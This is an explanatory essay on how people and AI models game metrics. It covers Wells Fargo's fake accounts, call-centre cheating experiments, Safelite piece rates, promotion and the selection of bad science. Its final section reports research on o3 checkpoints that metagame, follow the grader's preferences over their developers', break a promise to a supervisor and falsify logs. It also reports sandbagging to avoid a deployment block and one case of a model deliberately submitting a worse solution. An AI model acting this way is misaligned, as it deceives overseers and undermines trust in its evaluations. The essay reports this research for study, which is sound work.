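Carrie Tolstedt ran Wells Fargo's Community Bank from 2007. She and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, were responsible for the yearly sales goals. People at the bank called these "50/50 plans", because the planners expected only half the regions to meet them. The bank passed the goals down to regions and branches and ranked staff at each level against one another. Some managers phoned their branches several times a day to ask about sales. Each January a campaign raised the daily targets, so bankers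 often held back accounts from December to count them in the new year.

Bankers could also earn quarterly bonuses. In early 2012, these were $250 for averaging about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 for 11, and $800 for 13. A quarter has roughly 60 working days, so going from 11 to 13 took about 120 more sales, and each extra sale earned about $2.50. After 2010, missing sales goals could also hurt a banker's performance rating.

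The bank usually set its goals by adding growth to the previous year's sales, which included accounts that nobody used. Suppose a branch's customers want 900 new accounts a year and the branch reports 1,000. If the bank asks for 5 percent growth each year, the branch needs 1,050 the next year and about 1,103 the year after. If demand stays the same, the number of unwanted accounts doubles over those two years, from 100 to about 200. Soviet factory managers avoided this problem by never beating their plan by much.

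### How staff met the goals

Some employees forged signatures or used customers' details to open accounts and order cards without asking. Others talked customers into accounts they did not need, or signed up their own families. One branch manager's relatives had 81 accounts, including 24 in the name of a teenage daughter.

When the bank added checks, staff found ways to pass or avoid them. Bankers got credit for some new accounts only if the customer put money in, so they moved money from the customer's existing account into the new one, a practice known as simulated funding. An online bill-payment account counted only after the customer made a payment, so employees encouraged token payments. The bank also surveyed customers by phone. To avoid these surveys, one branch manager and her staff falsified phone numbers, which led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers.

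The bank had one measure that could have served as a fairly independent check, the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. This share fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, and simulated funding probably made even that figure too high. But from 2010 the bank tied district managers' bonuses to the measure, and by the end of 2013 it had done the same for bankers. Arizona's regional head told a district manager to keep branches above the required 87.5 percent and warned of the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100, much as ambulance trusts aimed just to clear their threshold. The share rose above 95 percent by 2016. Much of that rise was probably real, because the number of accounts with signs of simulated funding fell steadily from late 2013 to mid-2015, though some of it could have been faked.

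### How many accounts, and how many people

The bank's own analysis identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications between May 2011 and July 2015 that "may not have been authorized". Customers may have wanted some of these, but the CFPB found that employees had opened hundreds of thousands of deposit accounts and applied for tens of thousands of cards without consent. Dodd Frank Update's *OCC terminates 2016 Wells Fargo consent order over illegal sales practices* (2024) gives a later total of more than 3 million unauthorised accounts.

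Wells Fargo fired roughly 5,300 employees for these practices between January 2011 and March 2016. If they alone had opened all 2.1 million suspect accounts, they would have averaged about 400 each. More likely, many people who took part kept their jobs and some of the accounts were genuine.

Thousands of employees risked their jobs by falsifying sales, but this barely changed the headline figure that investors saw, the average number of products per household. That figure was about 6.2 at the end of 2013. The directors' consultants recalculated it without the unfunded accounts, the accounts with suspected simulated funding and the suspect credit cards, and it never fell by more than 0.04 in any quarter. They didn't remove accounts that customers funded but didn't need, so their calculation understates how much the sales drive inflated the figure.

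### Fear in the branches and rewards above them

Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 files on employees who had resigned or been fired, to learn the reasons for their misconduct. Most had admitted misconduct, and they often blamed pressure to sell but seldom mentioned bonuses. This evidence is limited because blaming pressure is more flattering than admitting greed, and the lawyers didn't choose the files at random. But the bonus for each extra sale was small, and the bank's own investigators had written in a 2004 memo that the incentive to cheat came from employees' "fear of losing their jobs". Witnesses said that the bank did sometimes fire or transfer people for missing their goals, though the directors couldn't establish how many.

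Many branch managers felt pressure from their superiors, and some said they had broken the rules to help their staff reach individual targets. Junior employees frequently said that branch managers had directed the misconduct. Explicit orders from higher up seem to have been rare, since only nine of the files contain an accusation that a district manager gave them.

Managers above the branches could benefit from high sales totals without opening any accounts themselves. Sales made up a third of the requirements for a district manager's incentive pay and 20 to 25 percent of a regional president's. Arizona's regional head took her region from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, and Tolstedt held her up as a model. These managers only had to demand more sales and not ask where they came from, while the branch staff took most of the risk of getting caught.

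The directors had an interest in blaming executives who had already left. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls such reports only nominally independent and notes that a shareholder advisory firm had recommended voting against all four directors in charge. The facts the bank admitted in 2020 support the directors' account of the sales pressure, but prosecutors relied partly on evidence from the directors' investigation, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

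### Why the warnings changed little

In 2002 Wells Fargo discovered that almost all the staff at a Colorado branch had been gaming a sales campaign. The 2004 memo reported that gaming cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. It recommended that the bank reduce or drop sales goals and stop threatening to fire people who missed them, and noted that two other banks had far fewer such dismissals after revising their incentives. The memo went to the chief auditor and several others, but the directors found no evidence that its recommendations went any higher.

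Later warnings did reach the top, and by 2012 regional leaders were regularly telling Tolstedt that the goals were too high and led to misconduct. She and her closest colleagues thought the regions were haggling for easier targets. They also feared that cracking down on poor accounts would lose them good ones, and many witnesses said that Raphaelson was willing to accept ten poor accounts to get one good one. A senior colleague wrote in 2012 that Tolstedt was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric", so she may have felt she had a target of her own to meet.

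Tolstedt understood the danger in principle. In 2004 she wrote to John Stumpf, who later became chief executive, that a bank which paid its staff only for daily sales was "asking for trouble".

Many leaders also found the dismissals reassuring. When Stumpf learned in 2013 that the bank was firing about 1 percent of Community Bank staff each year for sales violations, he concluded that the other 99 percent were behaving properly. But the figure covered only employees the bank had caught in a single year. The division had roughly 100,000 employees, and at least 30 percent left each year. On those figures, about 250,000 people worked there over five years, so 5,300 dismissals would be about 2 percent of those people, or about 5 percent of the number of jobs.

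The bank's auditors made a similar mistake. They rated the controls "Effective" because the bank was finding and firing offenders, and they judged the bonus plans mainly from documents, without asking bankers how the plans affected them. The board had even less information. In May 2015 a presentation to its risk committee mentioned 230 dismissals but left out the much larger total the committee had asked for.

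### Callers who thought nobody was checking

We can't learn from the Wells Fargo documents how many employees resisted the pressure, because nobody knows how many gamed the quotas without getting caught. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues had much better data on this kind of question, from a field experiment they ran at an American telemarketing company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations to a nonprofit. There were 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

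The callers earned more if they reported more pledges, which gave them a reason to report false ones. To discourage this, the company called back some of the supposed donors. In the experiment, it varied how much of this auditing the callers could see, without telling them. It also checked calls secretly, so the researchers could count false claims even when the callers saw less auditing.

They wanted to test a common assumption in economics, that workers are "rational cheaters" who cheat whenever the gain exceeds the expected cost. If a false claim earns b, the chance of getting caught is p, and getting caught costs c, such a worker cheats when

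b > p × c

Suppose a false pledge earns a caller $1 and getting caught costs her $10. If the company checks 20 percent of pledges, the expected cost is $2, so she stays honest. If it seems to check only 5 percent, the expected cost is 50 cents, so she cheats. If every caller were like her, they would all start cheating once the audit rate appeared to fall below 10 percent.

A significant fraction of the callers behaved as this model predicts. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the trial, these callers sharply increased their cheating when monitoring fell, but many others didn't exploit the change. The summary reports a 78 percent difference between the two groups' responses, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones. That figure is not the share of the workforce that cheated. Nagin and colleagues describe the share who didn't fit the model only as "substantial".

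The average alone would not have shown this. If false claims rise from 2 to 4 in every 100 calls, every caller may have doubled her rate, or one caller in five may have gone from 2 to 12 while the rest stayed at 2.

We could explain the callers who didn't respond by adding the cost of a guilty conscience, h, in dollars, so that a caller cheats only when b > p × c + h. A caller whose h is more than $1 wouldn't fake a $1 pledge, however lax the auditing. But not responding doesn't prove that a caller is honest, because someone who cheats at every audit rate, or who hasn't noticed that the rate changed, wouldn't respond either.

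The same reasoning helps explain why firing people didn't solve Wells Fargo's problem. A banker could lose her job for faking sales, but she thought she could also lose it for missing her goals. If she put the chance of dismissal at 3 percent for faking sales and 10 percent for missing her goals, faking sales would look safer. The bank could have changed this by catching more of the people who faked sales or by making it less risky to miss a goal. Until 2013 it relied mostly on training and on catching people, and it raised the goals nearly every year.

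### Pressure and the person

Wells Fargo offers some evidence on how much pressure it takes to make people game a target, which is a separate question from how much people differ under the same pressure. As the bank's sales goals became harder to reach between 2007 and 2013, allegations of sales misconduct per employee nearly tripled, and they fell after the bank began to ease the goals. But the bank also changed how it looked for misconduct in these years, and newspaper coverage in late 2013 may have prompted more reports.

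A different call-centre experiment is more convincing on this point because it varied the pay scheme itself. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* covers more than 6,500 donor calls by over 80 workers. Paying workers by their rank among colleagues made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage. Wells Fargo's constant rankings might have had a similar effect, though its staff had much more to lose than these callers.

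Nagin and colleagues' experiment is better evidence than the Wells Fargo case about differences between people. The callers did the same job for the same employer, and they still reacted differently when auditing seemed to fall. At Wells Fargo, the managers differed as well as the staff. Through 2013, California and Arizona had considerably more suspected simulated funding per employee than other states, but managers there were also known for extreme pressure, so we can't tell from the regional figures whether the people or the pressure made the difference. Habits also spread from branch to branch. One East Coast manager said they had learned to bundle products improperly while working on the West Coast, and an employee who copies such a practice may never have thought about the sales target it was meant to meet.

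The callers who took advantage of weaker auditing tended to be those who saw their employer as unfair or uncaring. Poor treatment may have made them more willing to cheat, in which case an employer could reduce cheating by treating callers better, without auditing more. But the company didn't assign treatment at random, so callers who were already inclined to cheat may instead have been quicker to find fault with their employer, perhaps because it helped them justify what they did.

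## Promotion in firms and publication in science

When people differ as much as the callers in Nagin and colleagues' experiment, an organisation's results depend on whom it hires, keeps and promotes, as well as on how each person responds to its rewards. A firm can therefore get more of what it measures by choosing different people, without changing anyone's conduct.

### Piece rates at Safelite

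Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. It paid them about $20 for each piece of glass they installed, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, used records of 3,707 installers over 19 months. The company made the change in stages, so he could compare many of the same installers under both schemes.

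Allowing for the month and year, output per installer rose by 36 percent. When Lazear compared installers only with their own earlier output, it rose by 20 percent. About five-ninths of the gain therefore came from the same people installing more glass. He attributes the rest to a change in who worked there, because piece rates made the most productive installers likelier to stay, relative to the others, and helped the company hire more like them. (These percentages are approximations based on logarithms. Exact conversion gives about 43 and 22 percent, and the published version, Lazear (2000), reports a total of 44.)

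Sick leave is an even better example of selection. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60 percent because the installers who took the most sick leave had left and Safelite had hired people who took less. Individual installers took about as much as before. A manager who saw only the total might have concluded that piece rates had persuaded people to take fewer days off.

In this case selection mostly helped the company, because the measure, windows installed, was close to what the company wanted. Careless work usually showed up quickly as a broken windshield, and the installer then had to replace it unpaid and buy the new glass.

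### Promoting the best salespeople

An accurate metric can still be a poor guide to whom to promote. The Peter Principle holds that firms promote people for being good at their current job, and so end up with managers who are bad at managing. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), by Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue, tests this idea on almost 40,000 sales workers in 131 firms, according to the researchers' summary on Naked Capitalism.

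A 2019 World Economic Forum column reports that someone who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15 percent more likely to be promoted in a given month. But among those who became managers, having twice the earlier sales was associated with a 7.5 percent smaller increase in each subordinate's sales. The researchers could estimate this because many subordinates had also worked under other bosses, according to Chicago Booth's *Best Salespeople Don't Make Best Managers*. A typical new manager has five subordinates, so the difference adds up to more than a third of one worker's sales.

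The way firms choose managers could produce this pattern without sales skill making anyone a worse manager. Suppose a firm promotes anyone whose scores for sales and leadership add up to at least 10. A seller with 9 for sales needs only 1 for leadership, while a seller with 4 needs 6. Among those promoted, the best sellers will tend to be the weakest leaders, even if the two skills are unrelated in the workforce as a whole. Still, the finding suggests that firms gave sales more weight than they would have if they had only wanted good managers.

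The firms may have had a good reason to promote on sales, since the hope of promotion can make the whole sales force work harder. Benson, Li and Shue found that firms gave sales less weight in promotions where managers had more responsibility, and where salespeople already had strong performance pay. That looks like an attempt to limit the number of poor managers they promoted. In any case, a firm that promotes on sales will promote someone who enjoys selling as readily as someone who is desperate to become a manager.

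### Who wants a government job

People also select themselves into jobs before any employer judges them. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked whether dishonest students in India are more likely to want government jobs. They had 669 final-year students in Bangalore roll a die 42 times and report the results, and paid more for higher numbers. Forty-two fair rolls add up to 147 on average, and only about one honest student in a hundred would reach 173. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but about 34 percent reported totals that high.

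Students who cheated were 6.3 percent more likely to want a government job. To test whether the game reflected real behavior, Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance researchers had checked at random over two years. Nurses who scored above the median were 7.1 percent more likely to be fraudulently absent.

Both differences are small, and the students only said which jobs they wanted. The nurses also cheated less than the students, with about 9 percent above the 99th percentile, but the two groups differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence against selection.

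India fills many government posts through competitive exams, which could make the problem better or worse. In Hanna and Wang's simplest model, a person applies for a government job if

k + g(P, C) > f(A)

Here k is the government wage, g is what the person gains from serving the public (P) and from cheating (C), and f(A) is the private salary, which rises with ability. An able student gives up a higher salary to work for the government, so she needs a larger g. An exam that picks the most able applicants might therefore pick unusually public-spirited people, or unusually corrupt ones. This effect disappears or reverses if able people also find the exam easy enough to prepare for. In the data, cheating predicted job preferences no better among able students than among others, so selecting for ability probably wouldn't change the average level of dishonesty.

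### Moral mazes

A much stronger claim is that large organisations promote people who care about promotion above everything else. It draws on *Moral Mazes* (1988), in which the sociologist Robert Jackall used fieldwork among managers in large American corporations to describe careers that depended heavily on pleasing superiors and keeping the right allies. The *Moral Mazes* entry on the discussion forum LessWrong applies the term to businesses where middle managers spend most of their time and energy competing for status instead of improving products.

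Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Immoral Mazes*, an essay series on the same forum, proposes an explanation based on competition. A passage reproduced by HN Books assumes that everyone is equally skilled and competition is perfect, so that "holding anything back means losing even if undetected". A manager who goes home at five to see her children, or refuses to slant a report, loses to one who doesn't. After enough rounds of promotion, the people left at the top would have given up everything else. *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* treats Mowshowitz's argument as several hypotheses and sets out a narrower one, that adding layers of middle management makes an organisation more deceptive, more absorbed in office politics and less connected to its original goals.

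Jackall's observations are evidence of how some managers behaved, but the theory about who rises is conjecture. He met people who were already managers, so he couldn't tell whether their firms had selected them for these traits or taught them to behave this way. Merton had left the same question open about bureaucrats.

The theory also depends on how much ambition helps. Suppose one junior manager in ten puts advancement first, and such managers are twice as likely as the others to win each promotion. They will make up 18 percent of managers after one round and 64 percent after four. If they are only 10 percent likelier to win each time, they will make up 14 percent after four rounds. The Chinese graduates gained only modestly by courting a known evaluator, which suggests that the advantage may be small, at least early in a career. Managers also differ in skill, and the firms that Benson,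 Li and Shue studied did reward sales. But in more senior jobs, results are harder to attribute to one person, so ambition could matter more.

A good test would measure how much junior managers will sacrifice for advancement before they are promoted, then follow them for 20 years. If firms select for ambition, those who rise should have differed from their colleagues at the start, but if firms make people more ambitious, the same individuals should change over time. The study would also need to compare firms with many layers of management and firms with few. Jackall's fieldwork and the essays can't replace such a study.

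### Laboratories that copy success

Selection can also raise a metric that nobody is trying to raise. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) argues that poor research methods could spread even if every scientist were honest. This requires only that laboratories use different methods, that some methods lead to more successful careers, and that successful scientists pass their methods on to students and imitators.

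Publications seem to matter a great deal for careers. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research organisation. Those hired in 2005 had 12.5 publications on average, and those hired in 2013 had 22.

Their model has 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory has a power W, its chance of recognising a true hypothesis, and an effort e between 1 and 100, which represents how rigorous it is. Its chance of mistaking a false hypothesis for a true one is

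α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Every laboratory starts with a power of 0.8 and an effort e of 75, so the false-positive rate α is 0.8/16, or 5 percent. Effort takes time, so in each period a laboratory begins a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e), which is initially about 0.62. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

Laboratories do not decide to change their own methods. At the end of each period, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The most successful of another random ten then founds a new one, which inherits its founder's methods with occasional small random changes.

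The table uses these formulas to show what one laboratory would publish on average over 1,000 periods, with power held at 0.8.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 625 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 765 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it works faster, but a reader would have trouble telling them apart from 600 false ones.

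When Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power fixed in their model, average effort fell and the share of false findings rose. When they instead fixed effort and let power vary, laboratories ended up confirming every hypothesis they tested, a result the two researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

They also tried to stop the decline by having laboratories repeat published studies. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly. In a simpler version of the model, careful laboratories could do better on average if there was enough replication, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and did best. Selection favoured the top performers, so it continued to favour carelessness.

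*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the model from its description, and the original authors joined only later to discuss the results. It confirmed the main finding but revealed a coding error in the part of the original model that let laboratories change how often they replicated. In the corrected version, laboratories devoted nearly all their studies to replication for a while, because replications were certain to be published. As effort fell, new positive results became so easy to get that laboratories pursuing them took over again. Smaldino and McElreath published a correction (2023) saying that their conclusions still held.

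The model shows that the argument is coherent, but how well it describes real science depends on how much scientists' careers depend on the number of papers they publish. Smaldino and McElreath grant that the quality of a scientist's work and the esteem of peers also affect careers, and that in some fields this may be enough to keep standards high.

Their evidence from real research comes from 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. The average study had only a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this didn't improve, although methodologists had been complaining about it since 1962. The lack of improvement fits their argument, but the model produces a continuing decline, not a flat trend. Researchers who knowingly chose small, cheap studies could also have produced the flat trend.

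### Accepting a study before its results

In the model, much of the trouble comes from journals that publish only positive results. Some real journals now offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan before anyone knows the results, and the journal agrees at that stage to publish the study. A researcher who follows the plan can then publish even a negative result.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both.

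Publication bias alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose researchers run 100 studies and 44 give positive results. If journals publish all 44 but only two of the 56 negative ones, 96 percent of published papers will be positive. This could happen even if no researcher changed their behavior or knew what the journals preferred. Researchers who choose registered reports may also test riskier hypotheses, which would lower their share of positive results.

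### Strategists and imitators

A laboratory that publishes many small studies might be run by someone who knows exactly what hiring committees count, or by someone who learned the method from a respected supervisor and believes it is sound. Their publication lists could look the same. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* describes a model by Higginson and Munafò in which the researchers who do best for their careers seek novel results from small studies with only 10 to 40 percent statistical power. Smaldino and McElreath reach a similarly gloomy result with a model in which the laboratories aren't pursuing any goal.

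Strategy and imitation can also work together. Smaldino and McElreath point out that a cheater may invent a trick that then spreads because it brings success. A student who copies it may have no idea what it was for, much like the Wells Fargo employee who learned from colleagues to bundle products improperly. A laboratory that picks up tricks this way resembles a patchwork of habits in an AI model, though training may not act on a model as selection acts on people. Smaldino and McElreath assume that most researchers are honestly trying to find the truth, but they say there isn't enough evidence to tell how much strategy and selection each contribute.

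A change in the rewards would help to distinguish strategists from imitators, as with the psychiatrists' fees in Broward County. If universities began to hire for rigour and ignore the number of papers, the strategists should change their methods first.

Advice, by contrast, should help the imitator more than the strategist, who already knows that her studies are weak. Half a century of advice about statistical power seems to have achieved little. Perhaps many researchers were strategists, or perhaps those who took the advice published less and lost their jobs to researchers who ignored it.

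## Grader-following during OpenAI's o3 training

A university can't easily change its hiring rules just to find out which of its scientists are strategists. Researchers can get much closer to that experiment with an AI model by changing what the model believes about its grader.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, did this with checkpoints of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. These came from reinforcement learning aimed at making o3 more capable, before OpenAI had given it any safety training.

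### What the model wrote about its graders

o3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the simplest way to look for an interest in the grader is to read what it writes. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of "metagaming", its name for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in front of the model. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame when they base a move on something they know only from outside the game. Suppose a test asks a model to file a mine's safety records. A model that considers what the mine's inspector might notice is still working within the scenario. If it wonders whether another AI model will score its answer, it is metagaming.

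Metagaming became more common during training, both in tests of ability and in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be taking such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on such tests. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

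OpenAI saw very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over the same period. It may have missed some, but repeated cheating probably isn't how the model learned to think about graders. A model can also earn reward honestly by thinking about the grader. For example, a model that expects hidden tests to include an empty file will write a program that can handle one, which a user would want too.

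In one test, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The model reasoned more about the evaluation as training progressed. This increase did not occur when OpenAI instead told the model that a score below the threshold would block deployment, probably because doing well and being deployed conflicted only in the original version. The late checkpoint rarely acted on the conflict, deliberately scoring low in 1.7 percent of samples.

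The model's written reasoning is hard to interpret. It sometimes called the same test both an "evaluation" and a "training environment", and words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" gradually came to refer to things outside the scenario. The model may also follow a grader without writing about it. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to draw out this behaviour, an early and a late checkpoint mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took the action that the grader favoured in 39 to 42 percent. In one test, the model had to give a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The late checkpoint answered 4 in a transcript that the researchers chose as an example.

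### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a method that doesn't depend on what the model writes about its motives. The method measures something closer to evaluator orientation, though they call it reward-seeking.

They could have just told the model what the grader wanted. But a capable model may not believe an odd claim in its instructions, or may treat the claim as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users over the grader because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training:

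1. They chose a matter of style with no right answer, such as whether a program puts text in single or double quotation marks. The program runs the same either way.
2. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, in which the grader prefers single quotes. It wrote as many again in which OpenAI's leadership prefers double quotes. The documents describe only what each party prefers, because a model that read about other AI models using single quotes might simply copy them.
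3. They trained one copy of the model on all these documents, and another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used single quotes.

If the first copy used single quotes in 70 percent of its programs and the other in 30 percent, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its developers' preference would produce a negative gap, and one that ignored both preferences would produce a gap of about zero. The grader and the developers have opposite preferences here, whereas the two supervisors in the Chinese experiment wanted some of the same things.

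To average the results for different style choices, the researchers converted each rate p into log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts the same as a rise from 90 to about 93 percent. Without this scale, a model that already used single quotes almost all the time would appear unresponsive to the grader just because it had little room to use them more.

The researchers checked the method on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They trained one copy to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the method could identify which party each copy was trained to please. On short programming tasks, it was right every time. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still favored the grader slightly, though less than the original model had, so the training had moved it in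 the expected direction. The method therefore seems better at showing that a model has changed than at showing which party it is trying to please.

### A growing preference for the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, from early to late in training. They set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law on coding style, included as a control because a model should have little reason to follow it. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover the six pairs, three style choices and two versions of each conflict, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

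On average, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, whichever party the grader conflicted with. The researchers put the probability of a real increase at almost 100 percent in all three cases. The model's choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. If it had become more willing to follow anyone it read about, those conflicts should have shown a similar increase.

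The trend was much less consistent across individual tests. It was clear on short programming tasks, but mixed on a set of ordinary programming exercises and on tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma. On the ethical dilemmas, the probability that the grader had gained on users was only 17 percent, so a decline relative to users was more likely. Ten of the 14 sets placed the coding in situations such as deciding whether to disable a safety monitor. In 20 of the 30 comparisons these sets gave between the grader and another party, the probability of an increase was above 95 percent. The researchers don't know why the tests differed. Some tasks may have given the model fewer reminders of the documents.

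Memory could also explain part of the overall trend. The late checkpoint more often mentioned what it had learned from the documents, which might have widened the gap even if its inclination to follow the grader hadn't changed. When the researchers counted only samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. But this check is weak because it kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's samples on each of the ten added sets of tasks.

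Another possible explanation is that learning more about programming leads a model to associate coding style with graders, and to treat it as implausible that a company's executives would care about quotation marks. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less believable than the early one did, but the drop was fairly similar for all four parties, which is weak evidence against this explanation. A better test would set the grader against Python's official style guide, which Højmark and colleagues haven't yet done.

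### Breaking a promise to a supervisor

The results of an experiment on honesty are harder to explain by coding style. Its documents described situations where an AI model can't finish its task without secretly breaking a rule. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

Both copies then had to complete a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get permission to use any of the restricted tools, each copy had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the editing tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts for each figure.

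| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it had seen the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing didn't make it dishonest. The striking result is that the rate fell to 9 percent once the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that its developers' leadership wanted the task done. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than usual under both beliefs, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

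In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that the grader would test the code, it made the promise and used the tool anyway. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it shows that such reasoning occurred but not how often.

The pattern also appeared in a test where the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, much more than the early checkpoint's did. A developer who saw only that a model kept its promise 91 percent of the time would probably think it was fairly honest. But like the teacher who would drop algebra for handwriting if the examiner asked, the model might stop keeping its promise as soon as it thought the grader wanted something else.

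### Models that had learned to hack their tests

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where editing the tests could earn reward. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

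The documents did not cover editing tests. If the hackers had learned only to edit tests, they would have had no reason to follow a grader's preferred list style more often, which was the style choice measured here. The result suggests that they had learned a broader tendency to follow the grader's preferences. The smaller rise in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that it had learned reward hacking less strongly. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader, which may matter less to a model from another company.

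These models show that training in reward hacking can greatly increase grader-following. The o3 results suggest that such training isn't necessary, since o3's preference for the grader grew during a training run in which OpenAI saw little successful hacking.

### What alignment training changed

The released version of o3 had gone through further training meant to make it behave well, so it may not have followed the grader in the same way. Højmark and colleagues didn't test that version, but OpenAI's metagaming study compared it with the late checkpoint on several alignment tests. The table shows the share of samples that contained metagaming or a misaligned action, such as falsifying a record.

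| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Scoring low to avoid a block on deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Alignment training seems to have worked very well on the log test. The model might have learned to be honest for its own sake, or learned what such tests reward and stopped writing about it. OpenAI says it can't yet tell these apart. The contrastive-belief method could help, because a model that had learned only what the grader rewards should falsify logs again once it believed the grader's preferences had changed.

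The last row of the table is harder to explain by a simple wish for a high score, because a model with only that aim would have answered as well as it could. OpenAI thinks the released o3 scored low at least partly because of what a high score would mean for its deployment or abilities. A schemer might do that, and so might a selection-seeker trying to get deployed. But a model could also score low because it guessed that some hidden grader wanted it to avoid the block. The contrastive-belief method can't settle this either, because it doesn't show why a model follows its grader.

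Some evidence suggests that alignment training doesn't remove grader-following altogether. The original gpt-oss-120b, a finished model that OpenAI had released to the public, already favoured the grader by 33 points. OpenAI has also seen models reason more about reward when they were given more capabilities training after safety training, though it hasn't studied this closely. Metagaming appears to be very rare in ordinary use. Counting only what the models wrote down, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations, and in about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample of internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

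### Grader awareness in newer models

The evidence that grader-following grows during training comes from one run at one company, and mostly from short tasks. A related sign comes from another developer, Anthropic, whose *System Card* (2026) on the abilities and safety of Claude Opus 4.8 says that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. Anthropic found that this had only modest effects on the model's behaviour, but called it a trend worth watching.

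Some of this awareness doesn't appear in the model's writing. Højmark and colleagues cite a result from the same system card, in which Anthropic monitored a model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including cases where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. They also cite an incident in which another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

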